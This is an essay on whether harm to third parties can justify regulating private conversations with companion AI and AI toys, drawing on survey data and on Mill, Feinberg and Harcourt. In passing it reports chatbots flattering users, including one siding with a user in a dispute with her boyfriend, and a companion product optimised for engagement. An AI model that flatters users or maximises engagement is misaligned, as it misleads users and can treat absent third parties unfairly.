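# Can harm to third parties justify regulating private interactions between people and AI?

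## What makes an interaction with an AI private, and who else can it affect?

People use AI systems for friendship, romance and emotional support, and toy makers sell children stuffed animals that can hold a conversation. Both kinds of conversation usually take place at home, between one person and a machine, and both have drawn proposals for regulation. In liberal political theory, a state needs the right kind of reason to restrict what a competent adult does, and harm to others is the reason liberals dispute least. Whether that reason can justify regulating personal conversations with AI depends first on whom they affect besides the user.

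### Companion AI and child-directed assistants

Companion AI means an AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance, sexual role-play or emotional support, whatever the company sold it for. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines a companion by what it does for the human, regardless of what its designer intended. Replika, an app built for companionship, is a standard example. One Replika user wrote on Reddit of an "Earth-shattering thought" that the chatbot existed only through their conversations, and might sit alone or vanish if the user could no longer talk to it. The worry kept the user away from the chatbot for about a day.

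If companion AI is defined by how people use it, the definition includes products that aren't marketed as companions. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people in close relationships with general-purpose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. One Reddit forum for people with romantic AI partners has more than 75,000 members. A law that covered only apps sold as companions would miss relationships with general-purpose chatbots.

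A child-directed assistant is a talking toy, tutor, speaker or chatbot that a company designs for children or offers to them. Curio, for instance, sells stuffed animals that use a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to talk to children as young as three. Such a toy can also be a companion. Most parents do not want AI toys to act as their children's friends, but nearly one in five do, according to *AI in the Toy Box* by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families.

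Estimates of how many adults use companion AI depend heavily on what a survey counts. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots. In the same survey, 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The share seeking emotional support is twice as high among adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

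*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger figure, classing 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". That category includes people who use AI to amuse themselves, so the figure is a poor measure of attachment. Within the group, 31% consider their AI a friend and 9% have used one for romantic chat. These are about 8% and 2% of all adult internet users, which is closer to Pew's findings.

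Rates are higher among young people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

Figures for toys are less precise. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,004 American parents of children up to age eight, and 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering one, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many had bought one. Many children also talk to chatbots that are not toys. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 58% of American children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot. Among AI users aged 9 to 17 in that survey, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with an AI.

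### Three meanings of "private"

Calling a conversation with an AI private may mean that other people don't see it, as with a diary entry. It may also mean that the conversation concerns only the person having it. Philosophers call such conduct self-regarding, meaning that it doesn't directly affect other people's interests, or does so only with their consent. A third meaning is that the state must not interfere, because a constitution, a statute or a moral right protects the activity.

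Conduct can be private in one of these senses but not in another. A man who beats his wife in their bedroom acts out of sight, but his conduct is neither self-regarding nor protected. A motorcyclist without a helmet rides in full view, although most of the risk falls on the rider. A newspaper editorial is public and meant to affect other people, but liberal constitutions protect it.

The argument that the state must leave a chat in a bedroom alone because it is nobody else's business rests on two assumptions. The first is that a chat no one else sees affects no one else, and the second is that a chat that affects no one else must be protected. Both need support, but the first is weaker because a chat can affect people who never see it.

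A chat with an AI is only partly "unseen". A husband in the next room may know nothing about it, but the provider (the company that builds or operates the AI) typically handles every word. Users seem partly aware of this. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told an AI things they would not tell other people, while only 31% had "complete" or "a lot" of trust that their conversations were private and confidential.

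### The provider's part in the conversation

Unlike a diary, an AI answers its user, and its provider can quickly change how it behaves. The provider decides how the AI responds, what it remembers and what to optimise for. Knox and colleagues give the example of XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot whose makers explicitly optimised it for engagement. Providers of AI toys also gather data from the home, which Common Sense Media found includes voice recordings, transcripts and behavioural data.

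Lee and colleagues give some evidence of how much this power matters to users. They analysed 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13, all in late 2025, a few months after OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT. Participants found companies' model updates and new guardrails more disruptive to their relationships than the views of friends, online communities or the public. Some wrote instructions to restore their companion's old personality, or moved the companion to a rival company's system. The sample is small and comes from communities devoted to AI relationships, so it describes only committed users.

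A private chat with an AI therefore involves at least two parties with interests of their own, the user and the provider. Lawmakers can impose a ban on use, for example by making it an offence for an adult to have a romance with a chatbot, or they can impose a design duty on the provider. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, takes the second approach. According to the Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025), it requires operators of companion chatbots to have suicide-prevention protocols, disclose that the user is talking to an AI and give minors regular reminders.

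The word "ban" can blur this difference. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues in Brookings' *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026) that most so-called bans on companion bots are really product recalls. They don't police users, but take unsafe bots that simulate human relationships off the market and allow them to return once they are safe.

Rules on providers are easier to justify than rules on users, since they involve no searches and no punishment of lonely people. But they still need a justification when they narrow what informed adults can choose. If no company may sell a product, adults who want it lose that option, even though no law forbids them to use it. OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to abandon a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT had the same effect on would-be users without any law.

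### Who else a conversation can reach

A third party is anyone affected by an interaction who is neither the user nor the provider. A spillover is any effect on a third party, good or bad. For example, a user who rehearses an apology with a chatbot and then delivers it well has produced a good spillover. Whether a bad spillover amounts to a harm is a separate question.

The nearest third parties live with the user. A partner may lose time, attention or sexual exclusivity, and a child may have a parent who is present but absorbed in a phone. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports that one in seven young adults in committed relationships chats with an AI romantic companion, and that more than half of these users hide it from their partner fully or in part. The underlying report is from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies, whose mission is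 to strengthen marriage, so its framing deserves some caution. The concealment still matters to the argument, because a partner who does not know about the companion cannot have consented to it, and consent is one of the things that would make the conduct self-regarding.

Private conversations with an AI can also affect the people they are about. In the Elon survey, 53% of companion users turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. One respondent, who argues with her boyfriend about how often to have sex, takes the dispute to ChatGPT, which "validates my feelings with reasoning". ChatGPT gets his side only through her account. If the advice is good, he benefits. If the model is sycophantic, meaning that it affirms the user more than the facts or the user's conduct warrant, she may return to the argument surer of herself and less fair to him. Among the companion users,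 35% say their bot sometimes agrees with them too much.

A user can also ask an AI to imitate a real person, such as a former lover or a colleague, who has never agreed to it. The now-defunct start-up Eternime tried to build lasting digital replicas of the dead, whose relatives might well object. For imitations of living people, the closest evidence is about fake images rather than conversations. A July 2026 survey by Common Sense Media found that sexual deepfakes among teenagers often depict people they know, such as friends, exes and classmates.

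Violence is the most serious possible harm. Someone planning an assault may discuss it with a chatbot first, and the victim may not know about the conversation. Recording bystanders is a far milder harm, but it could happen far more often. About a third of American adults own a smart speaker, and a toy with a microphone can record a visiting cousin, whose parents never agreed to it, as easily as the child who owns the toy.

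Finally, private interactions with AI could affect society at large. Bernstein worries that children who spend their time with an always-agreeable bot will miss the embarrassment, quarrels and heartbreak through which people learn to get on with each other, and will then seek out human company less. Knox and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to test, that as AI systems take up more places in people's social networks, less of the influence on each person will come from other humans. No single conversation could cause such harm, and the harm has no particular victim.

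Harm reaches third parties differently in each of these cases, which affects what a rule could sensibly target. An assault requires a further act by the user, which the criminal law already punishes whether or not a chatbot was involved. The device records the visiting cousin because of how the provider designed it, so a rule on the user would target the wrong party. The neglected partner suffers from the use itself, but a hobby such as golf can cause the same harm.

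### Four reasons for coercion

Philosophers usually sort a state's possible reasons for restricting conduct into four kinds. The philosopher Joel Feinberg devoted one volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1984–1988) to each. A proposed ban on sexual role-play with AI companions shows how they differ.

- **Harm to others.** The state bans the role-play because it damages the interests of third parties, for instance by making some users more likely to mistreat a partner.
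- **Offence.** The state bans it because other people find it disgusting or shocking to encounter. This reason is weak where the activity happens out of sight, since few people encounter it.
- **Paternalism.** The state bans it for the user's own good, perhaps because users become dependent. Paternalism is "soft" when the user's choice is uninformed or not voluntary, as when a company conceals how its product fosters attachment. It is "hard" when the user understands the risk and freely accepts it.
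- **Legal moralism.** The state bans it because it is immoral, even if it harms no one.

One law can rest on several of these reasons at once, and its supporters need not agree on which. The harm principle, which John Stuart Mill defended in *On Liberty* (1859), is stricter than the first item on the list. It holds that a state may use power on competent adults against their will *only* to prevent harm to others, so the other reasons cannot justify doing so by themselves. The principle does not cover children.

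Whether harm to third parties is a sufficient reason to regulate AI is a separate question from whether it is the only permissible reason. Someone can accept that companion AI harms some users' partners and still oppose a rule because the harm is slight or because the rule would require a company to read everyone's conversations. The second question matters for laws that mainly protect the user, such as California's requirement that companion AI companies have a suicide-prevention protocol. Someone who thinks only third-party harm can justify coercion could defend this requirement by pointing to the harm a suicide does to the user's family. They could also argue that a suicidal user's choice is not voluntary, which would make the requirement a form of soft paternalism that many liberals accept. If neither argument works, they would have to oppose the requirement for adults.

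## What does Mill's principle allow the state to do about private conduct?

A father's gambling or a daughter's drinking hurts the rest of the family. If this kind of harm is enough to let the state intervene, the harm principle protects hardly anything, because almost everyone's mistakes hurt someone else. John Stuart Mill saw this problem and spent a good part of *On Liberty* trying to answer it.

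### What the principle covers

Mill applies the harm principle to "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as to the law, so a village that hounds a man for his harmless habits violates it, as does a court that fines him for them. His friends may still argue with him, plead with him or avoid him.

Mill counts conduct that affects other people as self-regarding only if their consent is "free, voluntary, and undeceived". Indirect effects do not by themselves take conduct out of the protected area, since anything that affects a person may affect others through that person.

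Mill's principle gives conduct in the home no special protection from the state. Mill complains of the "almost despotic power of husbands over wives" and thinks the state must closely watch any power it lets one person hold over another.

Mill also doesn't think that harm to others is enough by itself to justify interference. Once someone's conduct damages other people's interests, society has jurisdiction over it, but must still ask whether interfering would do more good than leaving it alone. For example, someone who wins a post in an overcrowded profession harms the losing candidates, but Mill thinks society should intervene only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Mill accepts that harm to others always gives some reason to regulate, but denies that the reason is always conclusive.

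### When a private vice becomes other people's business

Mill considers at length the objection that nobody lives in isolation. His imagined critic argues that a man who ruins himself financially hurts those he supported, and that one who ruins his health becomes a burden on others and can no longer do his share. Even if he harms nobody directly, he sets a bad example. The critic therefore asks why the law should not suppress gambling, drunkenness and idleness, when long experience has shown that they do nobody any good.

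Mill accepts that harm people do to themselves may seriously affect those close to them and, to a lesser degree, society at large, but he denies that this is enough to justify interference. Private conduct loses its protection when it leads someone to violate "a distinct and assignable obligation" to another person. "Assignable" means that we can identify who owed the duty and to whom.

Mill would allow the state to punish a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to pay his debts or support his family, but for failing his creditors or family, not for the extravagance. The man would be just as guilty if he had put the same money into the most prudent investment. Mill makes the same point with George Barnwell, whom Victorian readers knew from an old ballad and play. Barnwell murdered his uncle to get money for his mistress, and he would still have been hanged if he had wanted the money to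 start a business.

The distinction affects what a sensible law would look like. A law against extravagance would apply to a rich bachelor who owes nothing to anyone, but not to a father who starves his children to buy railway shares. A law that enforces child support would apply to any father who fails to provide for his children, whatever he spent the money on. Mill would even let the state force a man to work if idleness or any other avoidable cause keeps him from supporting his children.

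Mill treats grief and neglect more leniently. He says that a man whose bad habits make his family miserable deserves reproach for unkindness, but so does a man whose respectable habits have the same effect. The proper penalty is usually other people's disapproval, because conduct can be inconsiderate without violating anyone's rights. For example, a husband who spends every evening at his chess club may well deserve his wife's anger, but it would be absurd for the state to fine him.

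Marriage is harder because spouses make each other promises. Mill thinks people take on new moral obligations when they encourage someone to build a life on the expectation that they will keep acting in a certain way. In the case of divorce, he holds that these obligations should greatly affect whether a spouse is morally free to leave, but should not much affect whether the law permits it. So even an obligation to a specific person doesn't always call for legal enforcement.

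Mill also allows the state to punish private conduct that conflicts with a duty to the public. He thinks nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a soldier or policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. The drunkenness need not have caused any harm, since "a definite risk of damage" is enough. Mill does not say how large the risk must be, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the worse the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to justify a rule.

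Mill calls the remaining kind of injury "constructive". For example, someone ruins a promising career by drinking, and society loses the work they would have done. They have broken no specific duty to the public and caused no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person except themselves. Mill thinks society can bear this inconvenience for the sake of freedom.

Mill gives several reasons against interfering with private conduct. Society controls people's upbringing throughout their childhood, so if many of them grow up unable to govern themselves, society is to blame. A bad example can also deter, because anyone who sees the vice can usually see its painful results too. The reason he considers strongest is that the public judges such matters poorly. A majority is at least judging its own interests when it decides how people must treat one another, but when it decides how others should live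 for their own good, it tends to mistake its tastes for their welfare, and "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

Mill tested this view against the temperance campaigners of his day. The secretary of an association that wanted to ban alcohol sales argued that the drink trade invaded his "social rights". He said it created disorder, produced misery that he paid taxes to relieve, and weakened the society he depended on. Mill thought the claim monstrous because it would give each person a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they ought.

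That answers the complaint about a weakened society better than the complaints about disorder and taxes, because drunken assaults have victims and someone pays for the poorhouse. Mill has a separate remedy for the assaults, at least. The state may place someone convicted of violence while drunk under a special restriction that makes getting drunk again an offence. This deals with a known danger without restricting anyone else's drinking. It offers little help when a great many people each cause a small part of the harm, a problem that later theorists such as Feinberg had to address.

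### Sellers and others who profit

Chapter V of *On Liberty* also considers the people who supply a vice. Mill writes that trade is "a social act", so society has jurisdiction over sellers that it does not have over solitary drinkers. The state may require sellers to keep their goods unadulterated and their workplaces safe. Whether it should fix their prices depends on what works, and he thinks free trade generally works better.

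But some rules on sellers are in effect rules on buyers. Mill argues that the Maine Law, the American ban on selling alcohol, restricted drinkers, although its supporters could say it left them alone. The state, he says, might just as well forbid a man to drink wine as make it impossible for him to get any. Judging a restriction on a seller therefore requires looking at what the buyer can still do.

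Poisons show how he would draw the line. If people used them only for murder, the state could ban them, but they also have innocent and useful purposes. Mill considers several ways to regulate the sale:

- **A warning label** is acceptable, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the thing is poisonous.
- **A doctor's certificate for every purchase** is not. It would always make the poison more expensive for people with a legitimate use, and would sometimes stop them getting it at all.
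- **A register of sales** is acceptable. The seller could have to record the time, the buyer's name and address, the exact quantity and the stated purpose. If there is no prescription, a third person might have to be present.

The register of poison sales slightly inconveniences honest buyers but makes it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

In the same chapter, Mill considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to collapse and there's no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, since he does not want to fall in the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and then let him decide. Mill makes an exception for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents full use of their judgement. The exception allows more intervention the more readily one finds people to be in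 such a state.

Mill judges taxes on alcohol and other stimulants by their purpose. He thinks a tax meant only to make drink harder to get differs from a ban only in degree, because it amounts to a prohibition for people who can't afford the higher price and a fine for those who can. But governments have to raise money by taxing some goods, and he thinks they may as well choose those that people can best do without, especially those that are harmful in large quantities. He therefore approves of taxing stimulants up to the point that yields the most revenue.

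Mill treats pubs similarly. The state may license only respectable landlords, set opening hours and close a house where fights keep breaking out, because such places do lead to offences against other people. It may not limit the number of pubs simply to reduce temptation, because he says that would treat working people as children.

Mill is least sure about people who make a living by encouraging a vice. He says the law must tolerate gambling and fornication, but he asks whether a person should be free to keep a gambling-house or be a pimp. He starts from the view that if people may do a thing, others must be free to advise them to do it, but he is unsure whether this holds when the adviser profits.

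Mill gives arguments for and against tolerating people who run gambling-houses. The argument for tolerating them is that being paid for something doesn't make it a crime, and that society shouldn't punish someone for providing the table if it has no business deciding that gambling is wrong for the gambler. The argument against is that the state may at least treat the value of gambling as an open question, and may want people to make up their own minds without pressure from someone who gains if they choose badly. On this second view, people could still gamble at home or in a members' club, but public gambling-houses would have to close, or at least operate so discreetly that only people who looked for them would find them.

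Mill finds "considerable force" in the arguments for punishing pimps, but "will not venture to decide" whether they justify punishing the accessory while the principal goes free. In *John Stuart Mill's Passage on Pimps and the Limits on Free Speech*, Mark Tunick, a political scientist at Florida Atlantic University, argues that Mill is seriously considering a reason for coercion other than harm to third parties. On his reading, the reason is that the pimp's persuasion undermines people's ability to decide for themselves, for purposes the state regards as immoral.

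Mill leaves the question about pimps open, so that passage shows only that he took this reason seriously. He is more definite that the state may not ban wine merchants and publicans, because people need them for legitimate drinking. But he calls their interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" and thinks it justifies "restrictions" and "guarantees" that would otherwise infringe liberty. This is better evidence than the pimp passage that he would hold a seller to stricter rules than a user. It is also relevant to any company that earns more when its customers overindulge, including providers of companion AI.

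### Must the person restrained be the one causing the harm?

Readers have argued for half a century over an ambiguity in Mill's principle. He says that power may be used to prevent harm to others, but also that the conduct to be deterred must be of a kind that brings evil on someone else. The two statements usually permit the same coercion, but only the first permits the state to prevent a harm by coercing somebody who isn't causing it.

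D. G. Brown argued in 1972 for a harm-causation reading of Mill's principle, on which the state may restrict only conduct that itself harms others or risks doing so. David Lyons replied in *Liberty and Harm to Others* (1979) that Mill's applications of the principle are the best guide to its meaning, and they seem to require a wider reading. On Lyons's harm-prevention reading, the state may restrict any conduct if doing so prevents harm to others, whoever or whatever would have caused it.

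The main evidence for Lyons's reading is a list in Mill's first chapter of things people may be compelled to do, including giving evidence in court, saving a life and protecting the defenceless. Mill justifies the list by saying that a person may cause evil "not only by his actions but by his inaction". Brown disagreed. If somebody pushes a man into a river and a passer-by fails to pull him out, the passer-by may be to blame, and may even deserve punishment. But as The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* explains Brown's argument, it doesn't follow that the passer-by caused the drowning.

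The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches a similar result by asking what the victim's situation is compared with. A child drowning in a pond is no worse off because I walked past than if I had never been there. The child is worse off than if I had obeyed a law requiring rescue, but that comparison can't justify the law, because then every failure to help would count as a harm. Still, drowning harms the child, and a rescue would prevent that harm. So if Mill is right that his principle allows a duty to rescue, it looks like a principle about preventing harm.

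In 2024 Tunick defended Brown with different evidence, Mill's opposition to the Contagious Diseases Acts of the 1860s. These laws let the authorities examine women suspected of prostitution and detain those with a venereal disease, mainly to protect soldiers and sailors. Mill told a Royal Commission that the Acts violated personal liberty. Yet they might well have prevented harm, since infected men infected their wives. Tunick argued that if preventing harm were all that mattered, Mill should have had no objection in principle to coercing the women. But Mill pointed out that it was the husband who infected the wife. Tunick interprets Mill as allowing the state to coerce only the proximate cause of a harm, meaning the person whose conduct leads to it without anyone else's free choice intervening.

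Ben Saunders, a political theorist at the University of Southampton, finds in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* that Mill's testimony does not support this. Mill told the commission that if anyone had to be examined, it should be men as well as women, or failing that, men rather than women. He could hardly have suggested examining both if he thought the women were immune on principle. Tunick suggested in correspondence that Mill might have been correcting a slip of the tongue, but Mill later said much the same thing. Saunders also finds other reasons why Mill preferred to target the men. Mill thought the examination was far more degrading for women, and he worried that official inspections would look like state approval of prostitution.

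Other passages support the same reading. Mill would allow the state to punish someone for instigating the assassination of a tyrant, provided that an attempt follows and has a probable connection to the instigation, even though the assassin acts freely. In an 1868 letter, he wanted the law to pursue receivers of stolen goods more vigorously, because without them there could be no professional thieves. The drunk policeman also commits none of the crimes he fails to stop, although Saunders allows that he could be said to directly deprive people of protection they are owed.

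Saunders's argument is stronger, at least on the point that Mill did not limit coercion to proximate causes of harm. That doesn't prove Lyons right, because Saunders notes a middle position, on which the state may coerce anyone whose conduct is part of the sequence of events that leads to harm. This position would cover the prostitute, the instigator and the receiver of stolen goods, but would cover the passer-by at the river only if failing to act can be a cause.

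The three readings give different answers about whom the state may coerce:

| Case | Proximate cause only | Anyone in the causal chain | Anyone, if it prevents harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man knowingly infects his wife | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A dealer's readiness to buy stolen goods encourages theft | No | Yes | Yes |
| A passer-by ignores a drowning child | Only if inaction is a cause | Only if inaction is a cause | Yes |
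| A peaceful drinker buys wine in a town where other drinkers turn violent | No | No | Yes, if a general ban would reduce the violence |

"Yes" means only that the case passes Mill's first test. The state must still ask whether coercion would do more good than harm.

The last row shows the drawback of the widest reading. Mill warns that almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier. If preventing harm is enough to bring conduct within the state's jurisdiction, only the second test protects the peaceful drinker, and he could lose that protection if the violence were bad enough. The narrower readings protect him without any weighing. They also fit Mill's attack on prohibition as a violation of liberty, not just a policy that does more harm than good. The poison register fits the widest reading better, since it burdens honest sellers and buyers to catch a few murderers.

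Taxes for national defence are a problem for all three. One person's refusal to pay makes no noticeable difference to anyone's safety, so it is hard to identify a victim, as Mill's test seems to require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may have meant the principle to protect only basic liberties, such as those of conscience, association and personal taste, and not the freedom to keep all of one's money. Mill also lists bearing a fair share of society's burdens as an obligation separate from the duty not to injure others.

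The choice of reading matters most for people who know about a danger but have no part in it. Suppose a landlord overhears a lodger planning to poison his wife. The landlord has not helped or encouraged him, and the murder would happen in the same way if the landlord had heard nothing. On Brown's reading, it is difficult to see how the state could punish the landlord for keeping quiet. On Lyons's reading, the state could require him to warn her, and the remaining question would be whether such a duty does enough good to justify encouraging landlords to eavesdrop.

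## Which effects on other people count as harms?

Mill never defined harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* notes that he relied on examples and hints. A definition matters because almost anything one person does can leave someone else worse off. A shopkeeper who cuts her prices takes business from the shop across the road, a woman who turns down a proposal hurts the man who made it, and a neighbour loses sleep over what he imagines two men are doing next door. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, tries several definitions based on people's welfare and finds that none gives a plausible harm principle.

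Many theorists have therefore built a moral judgement into the definition of harm. Joel Feinberg did so in most detail.

### A setback that is also a wrong

Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, separates two meanings of "harm". It can mean a setback to someone's interests, the things they have a stake in, such as health, savings or reputation. It can also mean a wrong, a violation of someone's rights. When applying the harm principle, he counts an effect as a harm only if it is both.

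The owner of the shop across the road suffers a setback, but nobody has violated his rights, so he has not been harmed in Feinberg's sense. Less often, a person is wronged without suffering a setback. If a man breaks his promise to drive a friend to the airport, and the plane she misses crashes, he has wronged her but also saved her life. Bad luck doesn't count as harm either. Storms and illness can defeat a person's interests, but as Feinberg puts it in an essay on harm and self-interest, only human beings can invade them.

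Consent matters because it removes the wrong. A boxer who loses a tooth in a fair fight has suffered a setback, but he agreed to the risk, so his opponent hasn't harmed him in the relevant sense. His consent doesn't cover anyone else, however, and Feinberg thinks one person can suffer harm through another. If a mother has a stake in her son's welfare, someone who maims him sets back her interests as well as his. But when the son is hurt in a fight he chose, it is hard to name a right of hers that his opponent violated. Most grief over an adult relative's choices is likewise a real setback but not a wrong. Mill's leniency towards the man who makes his family miserable is consistent with this account.

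Feinberg also argues, against Plato, that making someone a worse person harms him only if he already had an interest in having a good character. Plato thought it harmed him severely whatever happened to his interests. On Feinberg's view, evidence that a practice coarsens people is not enough to show that it harms them. Feinberg also thinks people can be harmed after death, because some of their interests survive them. For example, a lie that ruins a dead woman's reputation harms her because she cared about her reputation while she was alive. This could matter for chatbots that imitate the dead.

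Some failures to act also count as harms. Feinberg holds that an omission can cause harm and defends laws that require easy rescues, so he would let the state punish a passer-by who leaves a man to drown.

Critics ask why Feinberg requires a setback to someone's interests. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who thinks immorality is itself a reason to criminalise conduct, says we care about harms because causing them breaches our moral obligations. If so, wrongs that set back nobody's interests might also give the state a reason to act. The setback requirement still excludes conduct that people condemn but that sets back nobody's interests. How much it excludes depends on what interests are, and philosophers disagree. Some think a person's interests consist in getting what they want, others in pleasure, and others in a list of things that are good for people whether they want them or not.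 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if moral goodness is on the list, corrupting someone becomes a harm again.

### Weighing gravity, probability and value

An effect that meets the definition gives the state a reason to legislate, but other considerations may outweigh it. Feinberg offers a set of "mediating maxims" for deciding when they do. He excludes trivial harms. Like Mill on one reading, he thinks the graver a harm is, the less likely it has to be to justify a rule. He also thinks that the more useful the conduct is, to the person doing it and to everyone else, the more risk others should accept. An ambulance driver and a street racer may pass a school at the same speed and endanger the children equally, but only the ambulance driver has a good enough reason.

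When preventing harm to one person means harming another, legislators have to compare the interests at stake. Bernard Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, sets out Feinberg's test, which has three parts:

- how vital each interest is to the person who has it
- how far other interests, private and public, reinforce it
- its "inherent moral quality"

For example, a drummer might practise at midnight next door to a nurse who has to get up at five. Sleep is more vital to her than practising at that hour is to him, and her patients also have an interest in her sleep. The third part covers people like the sadist, whose interest in watching others suffer may be strong but deserves little protection.

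Feinberg doesn't attach numbers to any of this. He says nobody could write a manual giving the exact weight of every human interest, and that legislators must ultimately use their own "fallible judgment".

### Drinking and driving to work

Some activities are harmless in most cases and dangerous in a minority. Feinberg's example is drinking alcohol. Most drinkers hurt nobody, but some drive into pedestrians or beat their wives. A ban would deprive the harmless drinkers of a pleasure to stop the others, and complete freedom would leave the victims unprotected. Feinberg intends his maxims to avoid both extremes. The state could restrict drinking where it is most dangerous, as drink-driving laws do, or try to identify the dangerous drinkers and restrict only them.

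It is hard to identify the drinkers who will become violent without also flagging many harmless ones. Suppose that 1% of a million drinkers, or 10,000, will become violent, and that a test flags half of them and only 2% of the rest. The test would flag 5,000 dangerous people and 19,800 harmless ones, so the state would restrict nearly four harmless drinkers for every dangerous one. With the same test, this ratio gets worse as violence becomes rarer. Whether the ratio is acceptable still depends on weighing how bad the violence is against how much the restriction burdens the people under it.

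Accumulative harms result from many acts that make no noticeable difference individually. Unlike a drunk driver, a sober commuter whose exhaust adds to a city's smog has no victim, because everybody's lungs would be just as bad without his car. The combined damage is still serious, and a principle that applied only to single acts would have to let it continue.

Feinberg's solution for these cases is for the state to work out how much pollution people can tolerate, divide that amount among those who want to pollute, and punish anyone who exceeds their share. Without such a scheme, it may be impossible to say which commuter is acting wrongly. The scheme settles this by setting a limit, and a commuter who exceeds it is taking more than a fair share. The legislature thus partly creates the wrong that it punishes, but the harm existed before the scheme, as lung damage that doctors could measure.

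This answer also makes sense of taxes for national defence, which are a problem for every reading of Mill's principle. The answer depends on our being able to measure the injury and to count and ration contributions to it, as we can with smog.

### When somebody copies the harm

Suppose a thriller shows a clever way to poison someone, and a viewer tries it on his business partner. Feinberg calls this kind of harm imitative. The film causes harm only through the free choice of the person who copies it, so one might hold that person alone responsible. Harcourt compares this view to the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do."

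Feinberg doesn't go that far. He discusses two feminist arguments for banning pornography as harmful. He rejects the first, that pornography defames women by degrading them. He takes the second, that it incites men to rape, seriously. He is open to a ban if better evidence accumulates, although he doubts that any simple causal story explains male sexual violence. In his view, the rapist's free choice doesn't by itself rule out a ban, and the case for one depends on how strong the causal link is.

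It is hard to establish a link between what people watch and harm to others. In 1985 the American judge Frank Easterbrook struck down an Indianapolis ordinance against pornography and reviewed the research in a footnote, which Harcourt quotes. Several psychologists had found that people who watched violent, sexually explicit films tended to have more violent thoughts, but national commissions in the United States, Britain and Canada could not show a direct link to rape. The evidence therefore supported an effect on viewers' thoughts but not the effect on their conduct that the argument for a ban depended on.

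Easterbrook accepted that pornography harms women, but he thought the harm only showed how powerful pornography is as speech, and that the American constitution protected pornography for that reason. Even a court that finds harm to third parties may decide that protecting the conduct matters more than preventing the harm.

### Distress at what happens behind closed doors

The neighbour who lies awake is suffering, but Feinberg's definition of harm gives little support for a law against what the two men do, because being upset is usually not a lasting setback to anyone's interests. Feinberg also accepts offence as a reason for coercion when it is serious enough. He considers how intense and widespread the offence is, how easily people can avoid it and whether they knowingly exposed themselves to it. He weighs these against the value of the conduct and whether it could take place elsewhere.

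A public display can fail Feinberg's balancing test because passers-by can't get away from it. What a couple does behind drawn curtains should pass, since nobody has to look. But some people are upset just by knowing that it goes on, and they can't avoid that by looking away. If enough of them feel strongly enough, the test might go against the couple. Feinberg concedes that it does not give liberals all the reassurance they need here.

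He therefore also argues that the neighbour is outraged because he thinks the men are doing wrong, not because he thinks of himself as the victim. The neighbour would say the same if the men lived in another town. Offence justifies coercion only if the conduct violates a right of the person it offends, and the two men haven't violated any right of the neighbour's. If the state punishes them anyway, it does so because it considers their conduct immoral, and it should say so.

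This argument works well for strangers but less well for a wife who discovers her husband's secret affair. Her complaint is that he broke a promise to her, so her distress isn't the impersonal outrage that Feinberg dismisses. Whether the law should enforce that promise is a separate question.

One could also reach Feinberg's conclusion by arguing that the neighbour's distress is a harm too slight to outweigh the couple's freedom. C. L. Ten's essay on Mill, reproduced by The Victorian Web, shows why Mill would have rejected this argument. Mill held that such conduct does not harm others at all, so there is nothing to weigh. This matters when a large majority disapproves. If each person's distress counted as a small harm, a million of them could outweigh the freedom of two people. On Mill's view, the number of people who disapprove is irrelevant because the conduct violates nobody's rights.

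There are also practical reasons for ignoring this kind of distress. Simpson (2018) argues in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* that regulating offence can produce more of it by encouraging people to take offence more readily. Laws against private conduct also invade people's privacy, because enforcing them requires someone to observe that conduct. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg thought that this loss of privacy, together with the anxiety and hypocrisy such laws cause, far outweighed the benefit of outward conformity.

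### Harcourt's argument that the principle has collapsed

In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their liquor stores and bars. Mayor Richard Daley spoke of home values, children and older residents, and denied that he was trying to impose prohibition. A century earlier, campaigners might have argued that drinking was immoral. Harcourt, a law professor, took the votes as a sign that arguments from harm had become so common that the harm principle no longer worked.

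The English judge Patrick Devlin argued in 1959 that society may use the law to protect its shared morality, partly because a society whose morality decays may collapse. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had produced no evidence for this claim, and that it deserved no more respect than the Emperor Justinian's statement that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Most legal philosophers thought Hart had won the debate.

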